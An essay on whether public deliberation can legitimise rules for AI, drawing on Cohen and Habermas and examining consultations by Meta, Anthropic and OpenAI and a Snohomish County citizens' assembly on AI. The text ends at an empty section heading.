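# How AI Affects the Public Deliberation Meant to Set Its Rules

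## Why rules for AI are thought to need public deliberation, and where the circle lies

Governments and companies are writing norms for artificial intelligence (AI), the laws, regulations and company standards that settle how people may build and use AI systems and how those systems should behave. Deliberative democracy, a school of political philosophy, holds that such norms rightfully bind people only if those people could settle or endorse them through deliberation, meaning discussion in which they weigh reasons and may change their minds before deciding. AI systems now take part in that discussion by answering questions about politics, choosing which posts people see and writing some of what people read. So whether the norms rightfully bind people seems to depend on a debate whose soundness may itself depend on the norms.

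Suppose that a few weeks before an election, a voter asks a chatbot whether the government should regulate chatbots. The chatbot gives a well-written reply with some arguments for regulation and some against, and remarks that heavy rules might slow useful products. Every statement in the reply may be true, but the regulation would apply to the company that trained the chatbot, and the voter can't easily find out whether the company's interests affected which arguments appeared or in what order. A second chatbot would be a poor check, since its maker probably has the same interest. If millions of voters do the same and the legislature acts on the resulting public opinion, it is hard to tell how much the public decided the rule and how much the chatbots' makers did.

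The voter is invented, but AI already curates news, moderates online conversation and informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces a 34-chapter handbook. For them the open question is how to engage with AI, and on whose terms.

### Legitimacy and the ideal procedure

Legitimacy here means the quality that gives a rule a rightful claim on people's obedience. People can accept a rule that lacks it, out of habit, fear or ignorance. Some writers on AI, such as Abiri (2026) in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follow sociologists in using the word for a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. That usage is respectable, but it cannot express what is troubling about the voter's case. If chatbots persuaded everybody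 that the rules for chatbots were rightful, the rules would have plenty of legitimacy in Abiri's sense, and the worry would be at its worst.

The deliberative account owes its best-known formula to an American philosopher, Joshua Cohen. Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, held that an outcome is democratically legitimate if and only if it could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals. An ideal procedure gives the formula its content:

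- It is free. Participants treat nothing as binding except the results of their deliberation and its preconditions, and they regard having reached a decision in this way as sufficient reason to comply with it.
- It is reasoned. Anyone who makes a proposal must state reasons for it, and the others accept or reject it on those reasons.
- It is equal, in form and in substance. Anyone may propose, criticise and support measures, and the existing distribution of power and resources does not limit anyone's part in the discussion. Existing rights bind the participants only so far as those rights set up the framework of free deliberation.
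- It aims at agreement. Participants look for reasons that all of them can accept, and take a majority vote if they find none.

A rule passes Cohen's test if free equals could have accepted it through deliberation. No nation has ever deliberated in this way, and Cohen offers the procedure as a model for real institutions to imitate. A critic might then ask why the state of the real debate matters, since a rule drafted by a company's lawyers seems to pass without any debate if free equals would have accepted it. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), a post on an academic blog, suggests a reply. Cohen argues there that actual arrangements must give people some basis for confidence that joint reasoning will in fact shape the use of collective power, and that gross inequalities of power undermine that confidence. The arrangements must at least include free expression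 and free association, because without them people lack relevant information.

Cohen adds a condition about how easily participants can leave. A firm that can move its investment elsewhere at almost no cost is unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning with its workers about labour standards. The same is presumably true of an AI developer that can respond to an unwelcome rule by withdrawing its product from the country, because it does not need to persuade anyone.

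### Habermas and the flow of reasons

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who died in 2026, asked how a procedure like Cohen's, which is easiest to picture in a single room, could work in a large state with a bureaucracy. His main answer is *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the book's central principle is that statutes may claim legitimacy only if they can win the assent of all citizens in a process of lawmaking by discussion "that in turn has been legally constituted". The assent may rest on moral reasons, practical reasons or a fair compromise, so the consensus is messy.

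Habermas describes democracy as running on two tracks. Parliament, the courts and the administration are at the centre and have legal authority to decide. The informal public sphere surrounds them and consists of unregulated conversation, journalism and campaigning, which Habermas calls "wild". When things go well, opinions and reasons pass from the informal sphere into parliament, parliament turns them into law, and citizens accept the law because they recognise the reasons in it.

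According to *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, an essay published after the philosopher's death, legitimacy in his view rests mainly on the expectation that well-designed institutions will produce reasonable outcomes. The number of participants matters less in itself, but inclusion and equal participation are needed to produce good public reasons. The essay also stresses that reasons must pass from the reasoning public to lawmakers, not the reverse, and that public opinion must not be merely a product of outside social power. Both points matter for AI because a chatbot whose maker has a stake in the outcome could affect the public's reasons as people form them.

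Habermas's *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) traces how a reading public formed in the coffee houses and journals of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and how its successor became easy for states, corporations and interest groups to manipulate through public relations. Habermas returned to the subject in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022). Corporate influence on opinion is therefore an old complaint, but AI may add an interested party that answers each citizen's questions individually and in private.

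According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Scheuerman objects that Habermas, in his two-track model, never identifies the institutions where public opinion turns into administrative power or explains how this happens. The objection seems fair, and it applies to every attempt to consult the public about AI, because even a good discussion doesn't shape a rule until an authority acts on it.

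Cohen's and Habermas's accounts can be combined into a working list of deliberative conditions that public discussion needs to meet if it is to confer legitimacy: freedom from coercion and manipulation, equal standing, access to relevant information, and openness to reasons. No real debate meets them fully. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson discuss the American debate over invading Iraq in 2003, in which each side suspected that the other's reasons were rationalisations and the invasion cut the discussion short. They still find it remarkable that the government kept trying to justify itself and that opponents kept answering with reasoned criticism. Debates can therefore meet the conditions to different degrees, and one that falls well short of them can still have value.

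### The whole debate as a system

Mansbridge, Thompson and several others (2012) argue in *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* for judging a deliberative system as a whole as well as its parts, so testing a single chatbot conversation against this list is not enough. The essay appeared in *Deliberative Systems*, a volume on the loosely coupled institutions and practices that make up public debate, including media, elections and experiments in public participation. In this approach, a deliberative system has three functions. Its epistemic function is to let people form preferences based on good and varied information, its ethical function is to promote mutual respect, and its democratic function is to include many voices and interests.

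On the systemic view, a chatbot's bias could matter either less or more than it does in a single conversation. A one-sided chatbot may do little harm where newspapers, unions, rival chatbots and opposition parties answer it, much as a partisan newspaper can serve a debate that contains other newspapers. But a slant too slight to matter in any one conversation could matter a good deal if a handful of systems repeat it in millions of conversations. The errors would then all point the same way instead of cancelling out, and inspecting conversations one at a time would miss the combined effect.

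### Mini-publics, citizens' assemblies and Deliberative Polls

Because a whole population cannot deliberate together, practitioners convene mini-publics, which are small groups chosen by lot to resemble the population, to deliberate on a public question. Organisers typically send invitations to thousands of random addresses and then draw the final group from the people who accept, weighting the draw so that age, sex, region and education roughly match the census. Most people decline, and although weighting corrects for the traits that organisers measure, it may leave others, such as interest in politics, out of balance.

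A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that deliberates over several days and issues recommendations. An authority, often a parliament or a ministry, sets the question. The members hear and question experts and advocates from opposing sides. They then discuss the options in small groups with trained facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them. The assembly delivers its report, and the authority decides what to do with it, a step called uptake. Scheuerman's objection becomes a practical problem at this step because assemblies can rarely bind anyone.

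A Deliberative Poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, produces measurements instead of recommendations. A representative sample of people first answers a questionnaire. They then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups, question a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same questionnaire again. The change in a person's stated support for a policy is called the attitude shift, and is usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some organisers also survey a control group that does not deliberate, to separate the effect of the event from the effect of that week's news. Fishkin judges the quality of the discussion by five criteria: accurate information, substantive balance (each side's arguments get an answer), diversity of positions, conscientious weighing of the arguments, and equal consideration of arguments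 regardless of who makes them.

These methods only partly solve the voter's problem. Organisers can secure conditions inside a room that nobody can secure across a country, but members arrive with opinions they formed outside, and somebody has to choose the briefing material. A mini-public's democratic standing is also in question, because even a group that closely resembles the public is only part of it. The political theorist Peter Stone argues that a lack of inclusiveness cannot by itself explain why critics find mini-publics democratically inadequate, and that the critics are implicitly appealing to other values, above all popular sovereignty.

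### Why norms for AI seem to need all this

Some rules for AI are technical, such as how many trials a safety test needs. A legislature can leave these to experts without losing legitimacy if the public could endorse the delegation. But many rules settle questions on which people who agree about all the facts still disagree, such as how a chatbot should describe a territorial dispute, when it should refuse a lawful but dangerous request, and how much risk to bystanders the benefits of a powerful model can justify. Experts can help work out the consequences of each answer, but their expertise does not show whose values should prevail.

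These norms also affect people who never chose to use AI. Abiri points out that AI systems already filter job applicants, triage claims and rank speech, which can affect even someone who has never opened a chatbot.

Companies now write many of the norms themselves. Developers of leading models publish "constitutions" and build in guardrails that, in Abiri's account, shape speech and access around the world without the ordinary forms of public authorisation. Abiri distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns what right somebody had to set those objectives. Developers tend to conflate the two, but a well-behaved system settles only the question of alignment. Better procedures inside the company don't settle the question of legitimacy either. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions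 about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta's holding such power over public speech. Abiri's point is about public belief, but it also applies to legitimacy in the stricter sense, because a fair internal process cannot replace rule-making by the people whom the rules govern.

Some theorists would reject the demand for deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites William Riker, who held that the idea of a common good for law to serve is an illusion, and Niklas Luhmann, who denied that reasons from civil society can steer political decisions. Anyone who agrees with them avoids the circle, but also gives up the most natural ground for objecting when an interested party skews the debate.

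### The circle in premises

For those who keep the deliberative account, the argument runs as follows.

1. A norm for AI is legitimate only if the public could settle or endorse it through deliberation.
2. Deliberation confers legitimacy only if the deliberative conditions already hold.
3. AI systems and their makers now act on those conditions, through persuasive chatbots, feed ranking (the automated choice of which posts a user sees and in what order), machine-written media and political spending.
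4. Because of this, the conditions hold only where norms for AI are already in force to protect them.
5. Those protective norms must themselves be legitimate.
6. Therefore every legitimate norm for AI presupposes an earlier one, and the public can never make the first.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premises 1 and 2 come from the philosophers, except that the word "already" has been added to premise 2. Without that word in premises 2 and 4, the argument would show only that legitimate norms and sound deliberation depend on each other, which Habermas accepted. He describes a circular process in which basic rights and democratic lawmaking create each other and neither comes first. He also includes technologically safeguarded living conditions among the rights that citizens must grant one another, so far as people need them to exercise their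 other rights. A rule protecting public debate from manipulation by AI could plausibly fall under that right.

Cohen's view is similarly circular. In *Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter quotes a passage in which Cohen ties the legitimacy of a society's basic institutions, in the eyes of its citizens, to whether those institutions provide a framework for free public deliberation. The deliberation that is supposed to justify the framework depends on the framework already being in place. Political theorists knew this puzzle from older cases, such as the founding of constitutions, well before AI.

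Premise 3 is hardly in dispute. Premise 4 is more open to doubt because it is a strong empirical claim that general laws on speech, elections and competition are not enough, and that AI's effect would spoil the debate unless specific rules restrain it. Premise 5 is also open to doubt, since a rule might protect the debate before anyone has established the rule's legitimacy.

### Influence, tilt and lock-in

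People who say AI endangers the debate about AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

The weakest claim is the influence claim, that AI changes what people think about rules for AI. It supports only premise 3. Teachers, books and neighbours also change minds, and deliberation would be pointless if nothing did. A large shift in attitude after a conversation with a chatbot would establish influence, but the shift might be good if the chatbot had supplied accurate information that the person lacked.

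The stronger tilt claim is that AI's influence favours those whom the rules would bind, chiefly the companies that build and sell the systems. The size of this influence is separate from its direction. Chatbots could move many people in opposite directions without creating a tilt, or move a few people slightly in the same direction and decide a close vote. A company might create a tilt unintentionally by training a system to speak well of technology in general. A tilt violates equal standing and, in Habermas's terms, lets social power into the formation of public opinion. It makes premise 4 plausible but doesn't prove it, because a public that knows about a tilt can discount it.

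The problem is circular only if there is lock-in, meaning that AI leaves the public unable to notice that the debate is tilted, or unable to correct the tilt after noticing it. If lock-in were real, further debate would not help, because the debate meant to repair the damage would already be damaged itself. Without lock-in, the public has the hard but familiar job of improving an unfair debate from inside. Evidence of lock-in would have to cover much more than a single conversation and show that disclosure, rival sources, journalism and opposition had all failed, or would fail if tried.

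Three questions make it possible to compare cases as unlike one another as a company's consultation, a citizens' assembly and an election campaign:

1. Who chooses the direction of the influence?
2. Can those affected see it?
3. Can the rest of public debate correct it?

The question about who chooses bears on tilt. The chooser may be a company that the rules would bind, a paying client, a public authority, a researcher or nobody in particular, and a technique that is harmless when one of them uses it can be objectionable when another does. The questions about seeing and correcting the influence bear on lock-in, and their answers can differ. Viewers may know who paid for an advertisement while the other side has no money to answer it, and a slant that no user detects may be offset because people also hear from sources that lean the other way. For the voter with the chatbot, seeing the influence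 would mean being able to learn who shaped the answer and why. Correcting it would mean that someone with a different interest and a comparable chance of being heard reaches that voter before the election.

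## Consultations run by AI companies

In 2023, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each sought outside help with the rules for their own chatbots. Meta held a weekend of online discussions in four countries, Anthropic trained a model on principles that a sample of Americans had voted for, and OpenAI paid research teams to design methods of public consultation. Such consultations don't require an existing law on AI, so they might let the public help shape the rules before one is passed. But the rules will also bind the company that pays for the consultation, and that company usually controls what happens before and after the public takes part.

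### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta's Community Forum on Generative AI took place on the last weekend of October 2023. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, designed it as a Deliberative Poll, working with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) that Meta chose to hold it in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,000 members of its opt-in panels in those countries. Roughly 5,500 expressed interest, the organisers invited nearly 4,000 of them, and 1,545 took part. Another 1,108 people formed the control group.

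The participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. The briefing materials gave arguments for and against the proposals. An advisory committee vetted these materials and supplied many of the experts. Software moderated the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members and stepping in when someone was uncivil.

Participants became stricter about consent on several proposals. American support for letting a chatbot use someone's past conversations without telling them fell from 44% to 34%, but support rose from 67% to 78% if users knew and could delete their history. After deliberating, more than 70% in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, without romance. Only about 37% would let informed users have romantic relationships with them.

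The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose over the weekend in all four countries, by between 4 and 9 points. This may reflect learning rather than a tilt in Meta's favour. Scores on factual questions mostly improved, and the share of Americans who agreed with a claim less flattering to the industry, that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, rose from 57% to 69%.

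The agenda is a better reason for suspicion. Chang and colleagues group the proposals under twelve questions, all about how a chatbot converses, where it gets its information or what it may be used for. None is about whether Meta should put chatbots into its social networks at all, or who should pay when a chatbot does harm.

Meta responded to the findings in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). Broxmeyer, a governance director at the company, described the forum as a complement to advice from experts and others, and wrote that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings to help plan future work. Broxmeyer's list of key findings says that participants' opinion of AI improved and that they accepted humanlike chatbots, but omits that large majorities opposed romantic ones. It also says that deliberation raised agreement with using past conversations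 if people are informed. Chang and colleagues' figures show that agreement with that proposal rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Meta released the full report at the same time, so anyone could check the summary, though most readers probably wouldn't.

Meta's use of the results is harder to check. On its overview page for the forums, updated in March 2026, Meta says an earlier forum on harassment in virtual worlds played a direct role in mute assist, an automatic speech detection tool. The page lists no product change that came from the forums on chatbots. Meta says public input can take time to implement and can influence many decisions. That is plausible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the chatbot forums are having a slow effect or none.

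### From public votes to a trained model

In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, participants' answers demonstrably changed a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the constitution, replaces many separate human judgements about which responses are acceptable. In outline, the model writes two responses to a prompt that might provoke a harmful reply, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Further training then rewards the model for responses like the preferred one, so a different list should produce a different model.

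*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, obtained such a list from the public. A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The survey screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this screening had produced poor data.

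The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements about how a chatbot should behave. The team supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

The team then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. The statements it judged irrelevant included a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because the team reasoned that a constitution could not give the model this ability. The training method could not add it, but the participant may have been asking the company to build it.

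To choose among the remaining statements, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a given statement, and multiplied the two:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s, in group A) × P(agree with s, in group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statement with unanimous support in one group and 50% in the other scores only 0.5, although a majority of all participants may well favour it. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number it had counted in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. It wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that the same training procedure would work on both.

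*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is roughly right, although the multiplication gives each of the two groups something close to a veto. A minority scattered across both groups, such as the followers of a small religion, does not get this protection.

The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and kept everything else the same.

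The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, such as for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness, but the paper labels the harmlessness score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

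When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists hold that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political survey questions, however, the public model declined to answer more often than the standard model did, and its answers were slightly less similar to those of every American political group. This lower similarity is consistent with the American participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which is different from asking for one that shares their opinions.

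The experiment therefore supports the claim that ordinary people's principles can replace a developer's without making the model less capable. It did not establish that the model follows those principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. The participants also never decided what should happen when two principles conflict, so that was left to the model.

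By Cohen's account of legitimacy, a more basic shortcoming is that the participants did not deliberate. They voted on one another's statements without having to give reasons or answer objections. Huang and colleagues suggest adding real discussion. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but it later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

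### OpenAI's survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each, under the name "democratic inputs to AI", for teams to design and test ways for the public to decide what rules AI systems should follow. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future versions of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

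OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller attempt. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did this without reading the Model Spec.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public agreement with the Spec than it appears, because the Spec is open to interpretation and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier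 training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

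OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was least willing to change the highest-ranking rules, which neither developers nor users can override. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Participants had judged single conversations, but the reviewers also considered whether a permissive rule could allow manipulation on a mass scale, including targeted political persuasion. Such harm may not be visible in any one conversation. This was one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping the final decision, and it was a good reason not to treat the rankings as binding. But it means that a rule protecting public debate rests on a company's authority, which premise 5 of the circle rules out.

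### Later forums and rulebooks

Meta held another forum in October 2024, with 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an "industry-wide forum" on the same subject in November 2025, in which 503 people from the United States and India deliberated. The companies taking part were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing materials, and some also supplied experts for the panels.

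Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if users had safeguards such as the right to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the event as a possible blueprint for the industry but names no resulting change to a product or policy. One advantage of a joint forum over a single company's is that if competitors all hear that the public wants a safeguard, none can as easily argue that adopting it would lose them customers to a rival that hadn't heard this. The organisers planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies.

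The evidence that public input has reached the latest rulebooks is weak. In August 2025 OpenAI promised that the changes it had adopted would appear in the next release of the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, said that OpenAI was investing in public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the revision on the grounds that models are becoming more capable and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

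According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Some of what participants said in 2025 may remain in the wording, but only because OpenAI chose to keep it.

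### Whether such consultations can legitimise the rules

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, has made the main criticisms of these processes. Its *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz argued that the companies set the agenda and often leave out the key questions, that they do not have to act on public input, and that the methods fall short of established democratic standards. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is supposed to govern can ever be democratic oversight, or is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

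The three cases support much of this. Their agendas covered how chatbots should behave, but not whether or on what terms companies should deploy them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and warn that their method could distract from the need for public input into how companies govern themselves. All three companies also kept the power to make the final decision.

The complaint about samples is perhaps the most serious for the companies' claims, which depend on participants representing a wider public. Chang and colleagues call the Meta forum's participants highly representative, but these people had joined a survey panel, volunteered for a weekend of discussion and then turned up. They made up under a tenth of those YouGov first surveyed. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something like it. Seven months earlier, according to a Pew Research Center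 survey cited by Huang and colleagues, only 58% of Americans had even heard of ChatGPT. The questions and dates differ, but the comparison suggests that the forum attracted people unusually familiar with chatbots. Weighting by age, gender and education wouldn't correct for that.

Anthropic's experiment deliberately excluded people unfamiliar with AI. This probably improved the quality of the statements, but it gave no say to people who are affected by AI but have never taken an interest in it. OpenAI's survey required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

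Siu (2025) offers a reasonable reply in *Let the Public Govern AI*, arguing that the realistic alternative to these consultations is a small group deciding behind closed doors, under competitive pressure and with blind spots that a more varied group could expose. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that ran Meta's forums and has helped organise hundreds of Deliberative Polls, so she has relevant experience and a stake in the method. She does not claim that voluntary experiments are enough, and she wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage companies to consult the public. Yet her example of closed-door rule-making comes from Meta itself, in press coverage of its internal AI guidelines nearly two years after its forum on chatbots.

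OpenAI and the Anthropic team released their participants' input as open data. Outsiders can use such material in ways the sponsor did not plan. Researchers, for example, used the Meta forum's results to judge chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that its public evaluations of AI systems also influenced decisions inside the companies in 2025, affecting model tuning, safety decisions and release planning. This claim comes from the organisation that runs the evaluations, and it would be more credible if companies named the decisions.

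Chwalisz and Siu agree that the experiments cannot stand alone, though Chwalisz calls them important building blocks. They still disagree about whether a company's invitation can be a step towards public authority or mainly makes the company's private authority look better. The answer probably depends on whether the company acts on the recommendations. If it promised beforehand to adopt the result, or to publish its reasons for each recommendation it rejected, the public could at least see when the company had overruled it. OpenAI partly does this by announcing rejected proposals, but it still judges its own reasons for rejecting them.

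### A constitution written by the public

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes a larger change. The public of a country or other jurisdiction would draft the constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require, or strongly encourage, developers to train every frontier model operating there on that constitution. The scheme would cover private companies as well as government systems, with special AI courts and arrangements for compliance.

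Abiri identifies two deficits in the legitimacy of AI systems that exercise power over people. The opacity deficit is that nobody can fully follow the reasoning behind a system's decisions. A constitution like Anthropic's partly helps, because people can read and dispute its general principles, but a particular decision may remain inexplicable. The political community deficit is that a model is not part of the shared life and arguments of the people it affects. Abiri thinks a constitution that a company writes for use everywhere does nothing to fix this and may entrench the company's power. If a particular public wrote the principles, it could recognise them as its own and revise them.

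The proposal addresses the complaints about agenda and power more directly than a better company survey could, because the company would no longer decide what to ask or what to adopt. It also fits the Anthropic experiment's finding that it matters which public is consulted. Huang and colleagues warn that Americans' priorities cannot stand for everyone's. But separate national constitutions would be costly for developers, which makes Cohen's point about easy exit more pressing, especially for small countries.

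Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and openly assumes that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. The proposal depends heavily on that assumption, and researchers had established little about whether models follow particular principles. If a model follows its constitution only loosely, writing the constitution gives the public only loose control over the model. Principles would also still conflict, and a developer or an AI court would have to settle those conflicts.

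AI and the companies that make it could still influence a constitution drafted by the public. A legislature would have to pass the law that makes the constitution binding, and AI companies would be free to lobby against it. Feeds and chatbots would also have partly shaped the drafters' opinions. But a public body, rather than a company, would convene the drafters and choose their sources of information. Several public bodies have already taken on that role by holding citizens' assemblies on AI.

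## Citizens' assemblies on AI

A county council or ministry that convenes a citizens' assembly sets the question and decides what to do with the answer, as the companies did in their own consultations. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, observes that the recent wave of assemblies is mostly European and mostly about climate, and that the evaluation of such participation is still at an early stage. Few assemblies have dealt with AI. One of the best documented of these met in Snohomish County, Washington, in 2026.

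### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County is just north of Seattle and has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3 to 1 to have an assembly advise it on the county government's use of AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Council members Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, sponsored the plan. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, had been looking for places to hold assemblies and organised and facilitated this one. Five foundations paid for it, though Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* does not name them.

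The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains that Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations to random addresses, then used software to draw a representative sample of 40 from the people who replied. It also hand-delivered about 250 letters to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 for about 40 hours of work, and the organisers provided childcare. New America's event announcement, *Assembling in the Age of AI*, says that 40 people deliberated, but Barrett and Greene report that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. Losing 11 of 40 members could make the sample less representative, especially if those who left were busier or less interested than those who stayed.

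The first of the three weekends, in early May, was for learning. The speakers included AI specialists from the University of Washington, a law professor, leaders of AI companies, a city council member who also works for the computer maker Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town. Al Hleileh also spoke. He is the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in government purchasing that sponsored Barrett and Greene's favourable article about the assembly. A journalist spoke to the members about earlier reporting on chatbots in city offices, and also wrote the fullest account of the event, KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

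The county executive kept county employees from speaking, to protect the independence of the process, so the members could not question the people they were writing rules for. Several members objected, as did Nehring, who had suggested sending the county's IT staff. The precaution was also one-sided, because people from the technology industry were allowed to speak, although technology companies, like county staff, have an interest in how a county regulates its use of AI. The members still asked for audits, disclosure and a right of appeal, so any industry speakers who hoped to soften the rules had limited success.

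The members also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, which suggests questions to emergency call handlers. Some members were dismayed that so many were already in use. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an obtuse AI operator, and then posted draft proposals on the walls for others to annotate. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found was wrong more than 15% of the time. Others thought 5% was closer to the right limit.

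On the last weekend, in early June, members voted anonymously on their phones while a screen showed the running count. A proposal needed 80% support to pass, which meant 24 of 29 votes. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. The only unanimous one was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, after considering the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy and accountability. Other approved proposals asked the county to:

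- make sure that humans always take the final decision;
- tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose the use of AI in replies to their emails;
- have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, and offer a way to appeal;
- audit each system as often as its level of risk requires;
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks;
- create a human oversight board of technical experts, community members and county employees.

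A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees, but not to replace a whole department or class of jobs, received 79% support. If everyone voted, that was 23 of 29 votes, one short of the 80% threshold. A high threshold means that approved proposals have support across the group, but it also lets six people block a change that the other 23 want. The final report softened this effect by separately listing proposals with between 50% and 80% support.

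Two members described changing their minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all and came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who arrived as an enthusiast, began to give more weight to social effects and fairness. These accounts suggest that people on both sides were open to reasons, but they are only two people's recollections. A Deliberative Poll would have measured the change across the whole group.

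The assembly's question was how the county itself should use AI. Its recommendations would not bind AI developers in general, but a county that demands audits could affect companies that want to sell to it. Some members found the question too narrow. Jessica Rhodes said that the facilitators cut short discussion of the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to attach as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that facilitators had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. But data centres are partly within the county's control. *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reports that in late June the council paused their development for at least six months while it worked out permanent policies.

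### Uptake in Snohomish and elsewhere

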